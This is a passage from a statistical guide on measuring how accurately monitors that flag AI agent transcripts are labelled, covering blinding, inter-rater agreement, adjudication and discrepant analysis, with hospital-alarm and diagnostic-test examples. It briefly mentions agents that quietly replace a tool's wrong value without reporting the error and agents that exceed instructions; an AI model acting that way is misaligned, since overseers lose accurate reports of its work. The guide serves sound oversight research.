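The blind annotators also checked a flag for "quiet replacement", which marks events where the agent used the true value instead of the calculator's wrong one without redoing the calculation or mentioning the error. Adeniji and colleagues drew 30 of the 1,020 events with this flag and 30 of 2,148 others, shuffled them together and hid the flags.

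| | Flags decided | Judged correct | Precision (95% interval) | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 23 of 30 | 20 | 87% (66% to 97%) | 50% |
| Annotator 2 | 28 of 30 | 21 | 75% (55% to 89%) | 71% |

These percentages leave out the flags an annotator couldn't decide on. Counting all of them as wrong, then all as right, gives a range of 67% to 90% for the first annotator and 70% to 77% for the second.

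The two precision figures are fairly close, but the annotators often disagreed about individual events. They gave the same answer on 24 of the 42 events that both could decide, for a kappa of 0.17. Part of the disagreement came from the definition, which excludes events where the agent repeated the same calculation. The first annotator counted 10 events as misses, and 8 of them were repeats of this kind. Leaving out those 8 raises the flag's estimated recall against this annotator from 50% to 83%.

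The difference between the two passes can't be attributed to blinding, because the annotators, the way of choosing traces and the procedure for recording answers also changed. The first pass also didn't measure the precision of the quiet-replacement flag, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 75% to 87%. To isolate the effect of blinding, the researchers would have had to show the same traces to similar annotators and randomly choose who saw the labels.

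Alam's checks have the same limitation. Two of the three early annotation sheets showed the annotator the program's output. On one, the program and the annotator agreed on 95 of 100 answers, and on all 100 after Alam adjusted the program to fit. In a later blind sample of 120 answers, agreement was 87% (interval 79% to 92%). Seeing the program's output may have raised the earlier agreement, but so may fitting the program to the answers used to check it. The later sample also came from different data.

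### How people respond to visible suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each person saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse-gas figure an AI had supposedly taken from each table was right. The researchers had actually chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

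Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues emphasise the reduced engagement and greater acceptance of errors. But accuracy was slightly higher in the group that had to type corrections, at 68% against 66%, and their regression showed no difference, so the requirement mainly changed which mistakes people made.

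Review forms often make one answer more work than the other. If "false alarm" requires a written reason and "real case" takes one click, labellers will probably confirm more flags, which raises the measured precision. Both answers should take the same effort. Beck and colleagues also suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another write the corrections.

People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, but they measured it instead of assigning it, so other traits of the sceptics could explain part of the difference. Fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants and making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong had no clear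 effect.

The experiment can't show how much seeing a suggestion changes people's labels, because every participant saw suggestions. Participants caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the annotation rules. The lower rate could be due to deference to the AI or to the difficulty of the task. On another difficult table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion, which seems to reflect confusion more than trust in the AI.

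Two labellers who see the same suggestion don't give independent opinions. Beck and colleagues note that studies of AI-suggested labels often judge quality by how well labellers agree, which can overstate quality when the same suggestions have influenced them all.

### How to blind the labellers

The evidence doesn't establish how large review bias is for agent transcripts, but hiding the verdict is cheap. A team can do it in these steps:

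1. Remove the detector's verdict and score, and also its explanation and any category it assigned. For a model labeller, this includes metadata in the prompt.
2. Add unflagged items to the batch. A team that is already labelling unflagged transcripts to estimate recall can use those, so this needn't cost anything extra.
3. Shuffle the items and give them new identifiers. A list in order of score, or a file name such as "alerts_07", reveals what step 1 removed.
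4. Give every item the same format. If flagged transcripts arrive as short excerpts around the suspicious step and the rest arrive whole, the labeller can tell them apart at a glance.
5. Record the labels before anyone compares them with the verdicts.

A monitor that can intervene causes a further problem because it can change the transcript. If it stops an agent, the flagged transcript may end abruptly or contain a warning. The team can cut each flagged transcript just before the intervention and cut the unflagged ones at similar points. Where the risk allows, it is better to run the detector on completed transcripts so that it doesn't change them.

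Without the detector's explanation to point them to the suspicious step, labellers have to read much more of a transcript that may run to several hundred steps, and they may miss that step. One compromise is to have a separate program mark a few consequential steps, such as file deletions, in every transcript, whether or not the detector flagged it. Another is to collect a blind label first, then show the explanation and record any change of mind as a second label. The team can then calculate precision from both sets of labels.

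None of this corrects errors that the labeller and the detector share. Correcting those requires a labeller with different training or better evidence. For example, if the detector read only the agent's account of what it did, a person could check the server's logs. A team that uses a model as labeller should also have people check the model's labels on a random sample of flags, because shared errors on flags raise the measured precision.

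### What labellers can still guess

Even in a well-blinded batch, labellers can partly infer which transcripts were flagged, because the detector has some skill. Suppose a team mixes 300 random flagged transcripts from the running example with 300 random unflagged ones. About 94 of the flagged transcripts are bad, while the unflagged group contains only 0.3 bad transcripts on average. A labeller who finds a bad transcript can therefore be almost certain that the detector flagged it.

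That guess does little harm if the labeller has already reached a judgement. The risk is greater with borderline transcripts, which labellers may recognise as the sort a detector flags. Including unflagged transcripts that look equally suspicious, such as those that scored just below the detector's threshold, would make guessing harder. The team should sample these as a separate stratum so that it can still weight the results correctly. Including them also changes the share of real cases in the batch, which can affect how labellers judge.

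A team can check its blinding by asking labellers afterwards which items they think the detector flagged. Guessing right more than half the time doesn't prove a leak. In the batch of 600, a perfect labeller who guessed "flagged" for every bad transcript and "unflagged" for every good one would be right about 66% of the time without any clue from the format. A better check is to use only the guesses about transcripts that the labeller called good. If those guesses still match the real flags, either the format reveals the flags or the false alarms look recognisably different from other good transcripts, and the team should be able to tell which by reading a few false alarms.

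Blinding labellers to the detector's flags does not remove bias caused by their instructions. If the instructions describe the batch as the output of a detector that is usually wrong, labellers can apply that expectation to every suspicious transcript without knowing which ones the detector flagged.

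## Agreement between labellers and how disputes are settled

Two people who read the same transcript without seeing the detector's output sometimes label it differently. A labelling team therefore measures how often the labels match and uses a rule to settle disagreements. In the running example, changing only this rule can move the measured precision from 26% to 44%.

Hospital researchers have used this procedure to study the monitors beside intensive-care beds. A monitor tracks signals such as heartbeat and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when it detects a dangerous change. Many alarms are false, and people can check them afterwards against the patient's recorded signals.

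### How three studies labelled bedside alarms

*Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias Using the Arterial Blood Pressure Waveform* (Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues, 2008) started with 8,636 alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms. Two reviewers separately examined the signals around each alarm and marked it true, false or, if they weren't completely certain, ambiguous. They gave the same definite answer on 6,402 alarms. On the other 2,234, or 26%, they disagreed or at least one was uncertain, and a single experienced physician or engineer made the final decision. A graduate student rechecked the alarms on which the reviewers had agreed. The researchers then removed repeated alarms, alarms without signals and patients whose heart pumps distorted the blood-pressure reading.

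In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), four nurse scientists used detailed written criteria to label every alarm of six kinds from five intensive-care units over 31 days. Under these criteria, an alarm for asystole (a stopped heart) was false if a heartbeat was visible in any of the seven ECG leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles. Pairs of annotators both rated 300 of the alarms, and the lead investigator settled their disagreements.

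The third set of labels comes from the PhysioNet 2015 challenge, a competition to write programs that recognise false alarms. *False alarm reduction in critical care* (Clifford, 2016) describes how experts labelled alarms from four hospitals as true, false, uncertain or reject (for corrupted records). An alarm entered the competition only if at least two experts had reviewed it and two thirds of them agreed that it was true or that it was false.

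| | 2008 study | 2014 study | 2015 challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the final set | 5,386 | 12,671 | 1,250 |
| Labellers per alarm | two | one, except for 300 alarms | two or more |
| Doubtful alarms | one expert decided | 15 left undecided | left out |
| False alarms | 42.7% | 88.8% | 64.1% |

Much of the gap between the last two percentages comes from the kinds of alarm in each set. The challenge included alarms for an extremely fast heartbeat, and only 6% of those were false. The 2014 study by Drew and colleagues instead included three kinds of alarm that were false 88% to 97% of the time. For the three kinds that appear in both sets, 82% of alarms were false in the 2014 study and 80% in the challenge. That match is partly luck, because for one of the three, ventricular fibrillation, the shares were 32% in the 2014 study and 88% in the challenge. One patient supplied 45% of the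 alarms in the 2014 study, but at least 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too.

The percentages are harder to compare because the challenge left out alarms for lack of agreement, and Clifford doesn't say how many. If it was 26%, the share that Aboukhalil's reviewers disputed or found uncertain, the false-alarm share among all the alarms could have been from 48% to 73%, depending on how many of the excluded alarms were false. Leaving them out also makes the competition easier than real use, because a hospital monitor has to handle the difficult cases too.

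None of the three studies blinded its labellers to the detector, because the labellers knew that every item was an alarm. The challenge's experts could also see how the monitor had classified individual heartbeats, if it had exported those classifications.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items that get the same label from both labellers. Some of those matches would occur even if the labellers answered without reading anything. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

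kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the first labeller labels a fraction a of the items bad and the second labels a fraction b bad, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa falls when one label is rare, even if the labellers are just as accurate. Suppose two of the readers from the earlier voting example each label 90% of good transcripts and 90% of bad transcripts correctly, and make independent errors. They read 1,000 transcripts each from a balanced test set, the flags in the running example and the whole population. The last column of the table is an alternative to kappa.

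| Bad transcripts | Both say bad | Only one says bad | Both say good | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 410 | 180 | 410 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 31% | 258 | 180 | 562 | 82% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 18 | 180 | 802 | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 |

In the bottom row, each labeller calls 108 of the 1,000 transcripts bad. The agreement expected by chance is 0.108² + 0.892², or 0.807, because two labellers who both answer "good" about 89% of the time will usually agree regardless of what the transcripts contain. The observed agreement of 0.82 is barely higher, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.807) / (1 − 0.807), or 0.07.

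The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid this drop. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the two labellers call bad. Gwet reasoned that labellers agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and his term assumes that guessing is rare when one label dominates. In the bottom row the term is 2 × 0.108 × 0.892, or 0.193, which gives an AC1 of 0.78.

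Kappa's fall points to a real problem here, though people often describe it as a paradox. One labeller calls 108 transcripts bad, and the other agrees on only 18 of them. These labels are nearly useless for finding bad transcripts, yet AC1 is at its highest. A team should publish the counts as well as a coefficient, so that readers can see how often the labellers agreed on the rare label. The choice of coefficient matters less for labels on flagged items, where real cases are usually more common, than for labels on unflagged items.

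Drew and colleagues reported 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.86 for their 300 double-rated alarms. If 11% of those alarms had been true, as in the full set, 95% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.75. A kappa of 0.86 requires about twice as many true alarms, so the 300 were probably not typical of the full set, even though the researchers say they chose them at random.

Even 95% agreement leaves room for many errors when one label is rare. At that rate, a second annotator would have disputed about 600 of the alarms that only one person labelled, compared with 1,405 alarms labelled true in the whole set.

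### Votes, experts and discussion

The next table compares five rules on the 2,880 flags in the running example, 31% of which are real cases. The labellers are as accurate as before, and the expert labels 98% of disputed flags correctly.

| Rule | Labels per flag | Wrong final labels | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller decides | 1 | 288 | 35% |
| Real if either of two says so | 2 | 385 | 44% |
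| Real only if both say so | 2 | 191 | 26% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 81 | 32% |
| Expert settles disputes between two | 2.2 | 39 | 32% |

A team can get the benefit of a three-way majority vote by having a third labeller read only the 18% of flags on which the first two disagree, since a third vote changes nothing when the first two agree. Neither a third vote nor an expert who reads only disputes can correct the 29 or so flags that both of the first labellers got wrong.

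A majority vote can also hide disagreement within a panel. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that looked for unusual treatment decisions, such as a missing drug order, in the records of heart-surgery patients. Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, judged whether 222 of its alerts were useful. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three physicians said it was, and 55% of the alerts met that standard.

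The physicians often disagreed. Pairs within a group gave the same answer on usefulness 59% to 80% of the time, with kappas from 0.18 to 0.60. The researchers published only the lowest and highest agreement in each group, but those figures are enough to estimate the number of split votes. A 2–1 vote produces disagreement in two of the three pairs, so the share of split votes is 1.5 times the average rate of disagreement between pairs. That is 43% to 47% of the alerts, or about 100. If half of those votes were 2–1 for useful, counting an alert as useful only when all three physicians said so would have cut the useful share to about 32%, and counting it when any one of them did would have raised it to about 77%.

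Some of this disagreement was probably unavoidable, because whether an alert is useful is partly a matter of opinion. A third vote shows which opinion is more common in the group. A team in this position should publish the split votes along with the majority result.

Using an expert to settle disputes makes sense when they depend on knowledge that the other labellers lack, but that one person's leanings may then affect all the difficult items. In the study by Aboukhalil and colleagues, the expert decided 26% of the original alarms. If disputed alarms were equally common in the final set, an expert who called ten percentage points more of them false would have raised the overall share of false alarms by 2.6 points.

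When labellers discuss a disagreement until they agree, one can point out a line that the other missed. They may also find that they understood the definition differently, which the team can then fix. But a senior or persistent labeller may win the argument without being right, and agreement reached through discussion is no evidence that the labels are reliable. The labellers should therefore record their separate answers first, and the team should calculate kappa from those. Drew's annotators met every week and emailed almost daily to work out a consistent way of reading alarms. This probably improved their labels, but their 95% agreement came partly from shared decisions about difficult alarms.

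### Weighting labellers by their accuracy

A simple vote gives a careless labeller as much influence as a careful one, which can make the result worse. In the PhysioNet challenge, where the voters were programs rather than people, the best officially ranked program scored 81.4 out of 100 on the real-time task. A majority vote of all 38 teams' programs scored 60.2, while a vote of the best 13 scored 84.3. Training alarms with known labels made it possible to pick the best 13. A team labelling new transcripts usually has no known labels with which to rank its labellers.

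In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each labeller's accuracy from the labels alone. For a yes-or-no label, it works as follows:

1. Give each item a starting probability of being a real case, such as the share of labellers who called it real.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate the prevalence p and each labeller's recall R and specificity S.
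3. Recalculate each item's probability from these estimates. Start with the odds p / (1 − p), multiply by R / (1 − S) for each labeller who called the item real, and multiply by (1 − R) / S for each who did not.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that 31% of flags are real, that one labeller has a recall and specificity of 95%, and that two others have 70% for both. The first labeller calls a flag real and the other two call it false. A majority vote would make it a false alarm, but the method weights each vote by the labeller's estimated accuracy. It starts with odds of 0.45 that the flag is real, multiplies them by 19 for the first labeller's vote and by 0.43 for each of the others, and gets odds of 1.6, or a probability of 61%.

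The method needs at least three labellers unless the team has other information about their accuracy. With two, the labels can fall into four combinations, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data give only three independent numbers. But the model has five unknowns: the prevalence, two recalls and two specificities. Three labellers give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them, provided that the labellers are better than chance. No independent numbers are left to test the model's main assumption, that labellers' errors are independent once the true label is known.

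If that assumption is wrong, two labellers who make the same mistakes can get high accuracy estimates because they often agree, while a third who is right gets less weight. This could easily happen with a panel of two similar language models and one person.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

When two labellers disagree about a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree 18% of the time, their average error rate is therefore at least 9%. It could be much higher, because they can also both be wrong on the same question. For example, two labellers who dismiss every flag without reading it would always agree, even if many of the flags were correct.

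Careful labellers can agree on a wrong label if they see the same incomplete evidence. The bedside monitors in Drew's study displayed two of the seven ECG leads. Movements such as brushing teeth can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous rhythm, sometimes in every lead but one. This happened in 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, and the monitor often didn't display the clean lead. Two nurses who saw only the display could easily have agreed that such an alarm was real. The annotators avoided this mistake because they read all seven leads.

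High agreement can also hide errors that all run in the same direction, which distort a measured rate more than errors that cancel out. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI systems that review scientific papers. The researchers inserted errors into 30 papers, and a panel of three language models decided which errors each review had caught. For one paper, one of the researchers made the same 132 decisions without seeing the panel's and agreed with it on 127, a kappa of 0.91. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a system with a catch that the researcher rejected, so the panel's detection rate for that paper was 34.8%, compared with the researcher's 31.1%.

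The rule for ties also affected the result. The full panel of three judges found that Skepthical, a reviewing system the researchers built, caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics papers. When the researchers removed one judge and counted ties between the other two as misses, the rate fell as low as 63.3%. It stayed within 1.7 points of the original when they counted ties as catches.

### Flags that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong

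Some flags, such as alarms that are correct but don't matter, fit neither label. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes an observational study that gave such alarms their own category. Of 2,942 alarms, 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were true and significant. The monitors' precision was therefore 14% if the irrelevant alarms count as real cases and 8% if they don't. A team can settle this in advance by defining a real case more exactly.

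A better definition doesn't help when labellers can't tell whether a flag is correct. Zubeldia and colleagues faced this problem when they measured false alarms by giving the AI reviewers the original papers, without inserted errors, and checking the problems the reviewers reported. These papers could contain genuine mistakes, so a flag wasn't automatically false. The researchers classified each flag as confirmed, false or ambiguous.

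The language-model judges agreed much more closely when they had a list of inserted errors to look for than when they had to decide whether a general criticism of a paper was justified. The correlation between any two judges' answers was at least 0.90 on the first task and between 0.32 and 0.58 on the second. Kappa was almost the same as the correlation on both tasks. The researchers checked the judges' answers against a person's on the first task, as described above, but not on the second.

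The published false-positive rate is the number of clearly false flags divided by all the flags a system raised. On astrophysics papers, it was below 9% for every system except two small open-weight models. For the nine other systems, the rate on machine-learning papers was below 10% for six and between 11.5% and 22.7% for three.

Ambiguous flags count towards the total but not towards the false flags, so they affect the rate as if they were labelled correct. The table's last column illustrates how much this could matter by assuming that ten of each system's flags were ambiguous and actually false.

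| System and field | Flags | Clearly false | Published rate | Rate with ten more false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, astrophysics | 106 | 3 | 2.8% | 12.3% |
| Skepthical, machine learning | 99 | 4 | 4.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with a short prompt, machine learning | 131 | 12 | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with a long prompt, machine learning | 69 | 9 | 13.0% | 27.5% |

Counting ten ambiguous flags as false could more than quadruple Skepthical's false-flag rate on astrophysics papers. A low published rate therefore means that few flags were clearly false, but the rest could be mostly correct or include many ambiguous ones. Zubeldia and colleagues plot the ambiguous flags next to the false ones, and any comparison between systems should use both. How a team counts unclear items matters even more when its instructions favour one answer.

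The method of adjudication may also explain part of the study's largest contrast. Excluding the two open-weight models, 30% of mathematics flags on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers were judged false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematical criticisms may really be less reliable, but the researchers also checked them differently. They relied mainly on computer calculation, which can often show that a criticism is wrong, while the panel that judged general issues could call a doubtful one ambiguous. The calculations came from Skepthical's own mathematics module, so the same tool helped to produce Skepthical's mathematics flags and to check them.

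## What goes wrong when only disputed labels are reviewed again

The previous section covered disputes between two labellers, but a labeller can also disagree with the detector by calling a flag a false alarm. A team may then ask someone to reread the item in case the labeller made a mistake. If nobody rereads the flags the labeller confirmed, the team is doing what medical researchers call discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

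A second reader who reviews only the flags that the labeller rejected can change a label from "false alarm" to "real case" but never the reverse. However carefully they work, the measured precision can only rise or stay the same.

### An example with 200 flags

Suppose a detector raises 200 flags, of which 100 are real cases. Each reviewer correctly labels 80% of the real cases and 80% of the false alarms, and their errors are independent. The first reviewer labels 80 real cases and 20 false alarms as real, so the measured precision is 100/200, or 50%. This matches the true precision only because the 20 real cases labelled as false alarms offset the 20 false alarms labelled as real.

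A second reviewer now rereads the 100 flags labelled as false alarms, and the second verdict is final. Twenty of them are real cases, and the reviewer correctly labels 16 of those real. The other 80 are false alarms, but the reviewer wrongly labels 16 of those real. The number of flags labelled real rises by 32, and the measured precision becomes 132/200, or 66%.

A team that distrusted its detector might do the opposite and have the second reviewer check only the 100 confirmed flags. The reviewer would again accept 64 of the 80 real cases and 4 of the 20 false alarms, for a precision of 68/200, or 34%.

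| Labels reread | Real cases labelled real | False alarms labelled real | Wrong labels | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Those that contradict the detector | 96 | 36 | 40 | 66% |
| Those that support the detector | 64 | 4 | 40 | 34% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

Every row has 40 wrong labels. Rereading only the disputed labels leaves most of the errors in the same direction, so they no longer cancel out.

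Rereading only the rejected flags has the same effect as the earlier rule that counts a flag as real if either of two readers confirms it. Rereading only the confirmed flags has the same effect as requiring both readers to confirm it.

A more accurate second reviewer reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. An expert who made no mistakes would accept the 20 real cases among the rejected flags and reject the other 80, which would raise the precision estimate to 120/200, or 60%. Only 20 labels would still be wrong, but all of them would be false alarms labelled real, so the precision estimate would be worse than the first reviewer's even though the labels were better.

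The size of the bias also depends on the true precision. If a share q of the flags are real, and each reviewer recognises a share R of the real cases and a share S of the false alarms, the two estimates are:

first labels: qR + (1 − q)(1 − S)

after rereading the rejected flags: q(1 − (1 − R)²) + (1 − q)(1 − S²)

If labels are 80% accurate and the detector's true precision is 10%, the first labels give a measured precision of 26%, and rereading only the disputed ones raises it to 42%. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found a similar pattern in laboratory tests. The bias was usually upward, and it affected precision particularly when few specimens were abnormal.

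### The argument over chlamydia tests

Discrepant analysis became controversial in the 1990s, when laboratories were evaluating new chlamydia tests that amplify the bacterium's genetic material. The reference standard was culture (growing the bacterium in the laboratory), which missed many infections. When a new test detected one of these, it counted as a false positive. Researchers therefore ran further tests on samples that were positive on the new test but negative in culture. If the further tests confirmed the infection, they reclassified the patient as infected and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

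Retesting disputed results can correct an estimate of precision that is too low. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people are infected, culture finds 70% of the infections, and the new test finds 90% and never gives a false positive. If the two tests miss infections independently, culture will agree with only 315 of the new test's 450 positives. The new test would appear to have a precision of 70%, even though all its positives were correct. A reliable follow-up test on the other 135 would correct the estimate to 100%.

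The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised discrepant analysis in *The Lancet* in 1996, and the epidemiologist William Miller published a longer analysis of its bias in 1998. Both objected that the new test helped to determine which samples were retested. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) partly defended the method in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. They found that, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, it gave only a small bias in specificity, generally smaller than the bias from relying on culture alone.

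Estimates of recall were less reliable. Green and colleagues found that the accuracy of estimated recall depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less. In the example above, if culture never gives a false positive, discrepant analysis counts 485 infections, of which the new test detected 450, so estimated recall is 93% when the true value is 90%. If culture wrongly reports an infection in 1% of uninfected people, it adds 95 false infections in people the new test correctly reported as negative. Discrepant analysis doesn't retest these people, so estimated recall drops to 78%.

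In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), Hadgu rejected the defence. Using what he called a typical published example, he argued that the method could overstate both sensitivity and specificity by clinically important amounts. He also objected on principle that a new test should not help determine who has the disease.

The size of the bias in a given study depends mostly on what kind of mistakes the first reference makes. In chlamydia testing, culture often misses an infection but rarely gives a false positive. When culture and the new test are both positive, they are therefore probably right, and leaving those results unchecked does little harm to precision. A person deciding whether an agent exceeded its instructions can easily make either kind of mistake, so the case for discrepant analysis in chlamydia testing only weakly supports using it on agent transcripts.

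Miller and others proposed applying a second reference test to every culture-negative sample, whatever the new test had found. This makes the recall estimate fairer, but it doesn't change the precision estimate, because every flagged item gets the same final label as before. In the example with 200 flags, precision would still be 66%.

### What the FDA advises

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, sided with the critics. When the FDA announced its guidance in March 2007, it singled out discrepant resolution and its problems. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* recommends against using results revised this way to estimate a test's accuracy, or even its agreement with another test.

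The guidance includes an example with 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. Researchers then check the nine disagreements against a true reference standard and find that the new test was right in eight. If they replace the comparison test's results for those nine patients with the reference results, apparent agreement rises to 219 patients, or 99.5%. However, both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they had originally agreed on. They missed six infections and reported one that wasn't there.

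The FDA also gives the true status of all 220 patients, so we can compare the rates before and after the revision with the true rates.

| | Comparison test treated as the truth | After resolving the nine disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40/45 = 89% | 45/45 = 100% | 44/45 = 98% |
| Specificity | 171/176 = 97% | 174/174 = 100% | 168/169 = 99% |
| Recall | 40/44 = 91% | 45/46 = 98% | 44/51 = 86% |

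In this example, the revision moves precision and specificity closer to their true values, much as Green and colleagues would have predicted, but moves recall further from its true value. Researchers who recheck only the disagreements see just the first two columns, so they can't tell which figures have improved.

Higher agreement after a recheck doesn't show that the recheck was accurate, because reviewing only disputed labels can turn disagreement into agreement but not the reverse. FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In the example with 200 flags, tossing a coin for each rejected flag would raise the measured precision to 75%, compared with 66% after an actual second reading.

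FDA recommends publishing the original table and describing the comparison method. It says that for the estimate to be unbiased, researchers must settle the disagreements with a reference standard and apply that standard to at least some of the agreements as well. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a later systematic review, describes discrepancy analysis as typically not recommended because its estimates are biased, and *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) uses it as an example of how bias enters a study.

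### Two trials that rechecked their disagreements

Researchers still investigate disagreements, which is fine if they keep the results separate from the main figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues, 2023) compared a rapid genetic test for joint infections with ordinary hospital culture on 1,544 samples of joint fluid. The test reported 79 organisms or resistance genes that the comparison method had not found. Further testing supported 76 of these and left three unresolved, but the researchers did not use these results to recalculate the test's performance.

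For organisms alone, about 190 of the panel's detections matched culture and 75 did not, a precision of roughly 72% against culture. Counting the confirmed detections among those 75 as real would have raised the precision to about 99%.

The higher figure may well be closer to the truth, since culture misses infections. But most of the extra tests used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies genetic material, as the panel does. Both can pick up traces from contamination or dead bacteria. Esteban and colleagues also didn't run the extra tests on the detections that culture had confirmed. Readers can weigh these points because the paper gives both the original figures and the outcome of the investigation, rather than only the 99%.

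*Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a panel that tests spinal fluid for 16 causes of meningitis and encephalitis, mainly by comparing it with a competing panel. The panel found 222 of the 260 infections that the comparison methods had found (85.4%), and reported 24 that they had not. After the researchers investigated these 62 disagreements, the 85.4% rose to 95.3%. Agreement on negative results was 99.9% both before and after the investigation.

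Nearly all of the improvement came from removing infections from the count. The researchers reclassified 27 of the 38 apparent misses as correct negatives, usually because a follow-up test found nothing. They also reclassified one of the 24 extra detections as a real infection. Five of the 27 reclassified misses had also tested positive on another laboratory test. Counting just those five as misses again would lower the 95.3% to 93.3%.

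Farnsworth and colleagues did not run the follow-up tests on the 222 positive results that both methods had found. Some might also have come back negative, and each of those would have become a false positive for the panel. The 95.3% therefore has less support than the 85.4%, even though it may be closer to the panel's real recall. Publishing both lets readers see how much the final figure depends on the recheck.

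### What disputed labels are good for

Rereading disputed labels is often the quickest way to find a systematic error in the reference labels. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had three language models judge whether answers to questions contradicted their source passages. To create known errors, they altered a fact in the passages before these or other models wrote the answers. The judges then compared each answer with the original passages and flagged any factual error.

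The reference label recorded only whether the answer had repeated the planted error. An answer that avoided that error but made a different one counted as error-free, and if a judge caught that mistake, its flag counted as a false positive. This happened when the judge correctly flagged an answer that credited an accounting rule to a change by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, while the source attributed the rule to a different body.

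By that label, 1,139 of the judges' 1,348 flags were correct, a precision of 84%. A human reviewer then examined 25 of the 209 apparent false positives and confirmed none as a false alarm. Twenty-two were real errors of another kind, two were mistakes in the reference label, and one was unclear.

Selvam and Ghosh took a limited number of cases from each kind of answer, so the 25 reviewed were not a random sample of the apparent false positives. If they had been, finding no genuine false alarms among them would mean that at most about 11% of the apparent false positives were genuine. Answers in which the model had declined to answer or said the evidence was insufficient made up 130 of the 209 apparent false positives but only 8 of the 25 reviewed. None of those 8 was a genuine false alarm, but with so few reviewed, up to 31% of that group could still be. There was only one reviewer, who assessed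 the judges' verdicts and explanations and so was not blind to them.

Selvam and Ghosh present the review as a way to understand the apparent false positives, not to estimate how common real ones are. Twenty-five cases were enough for that purpose, because a mismatch between the label and the judges' task explained nearly all of them. They also checked some cases where the label and the judges agreed. The reviewer fully confirmed 21 of 23 flags that were correct according to the reference label, and found no missed errors in 31 unflagged answers that were labelled clean.

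A team that finds such a mismatch should correct the definition and then relabel the whole sample. If it applies the broader definition only to the disputed flags, some labels will follow the old definition and others the new one, depending on the detector's output.

### Rechecking agreements as well

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements and scale up the result. In the example with 200 flags, suppose the expert who never errs rereads all 100 rejected flags and a random 25 of the 100 confirmed ones. The expert finds 20 real cases among the rejected flags and, on average, 5 false alarms among the 25 confirmed ones, which scales up to 20 false alarms among all 100. The estimate is then 100 + 20 − 20 = 100 real cases out of 200, or 50%. It was 60% when the expert reread only the rejected flags.

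With only 25 rechecks, the Wilson interval for 5 out of 25 is 9% to 39%, so the precision could be anywhere from about 40% to 56%. An expert with time for 125 rereadings would measure precision more accurately by drawing about 62 flags at random from each group. Rereading every rejected flag makes sense if the team also wants to correct as many labels as possible, since it will then want to reread the confirmed ones too.

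The second reviewer should receive the accepted and rejected flags in one shuffled batch, without the earlier labels. A reviewer who gets only rejected flags can guess that the team suspects a mistake.

Random rechecking removes selection bias, but it doesn't correct the second reviewer's errors, which need a separate statistical adjustment. If the true precision is 10% and both reviewers are 80% accurate, having the second reviewer reread every flag still gives an estimate of 26%.

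The published report should give the precision before and after rechecking, along with how many labels in each group the team reread and how many it changed. If the team writes "We reread 100 rejected flags and changed 32; we reread none of the confirmed ones", readers can see that rechecking raised the precision from 50% to 66% and could not have lowered it.

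## Correcting the estimate when labels contain errors

A team that knows how often its labellers are wrong can correct the measured precision. In the last example, where reviewers were 80% accurate, the team can calculate the true precision of 10% from the measured 26%.

### From measured precision to true precision

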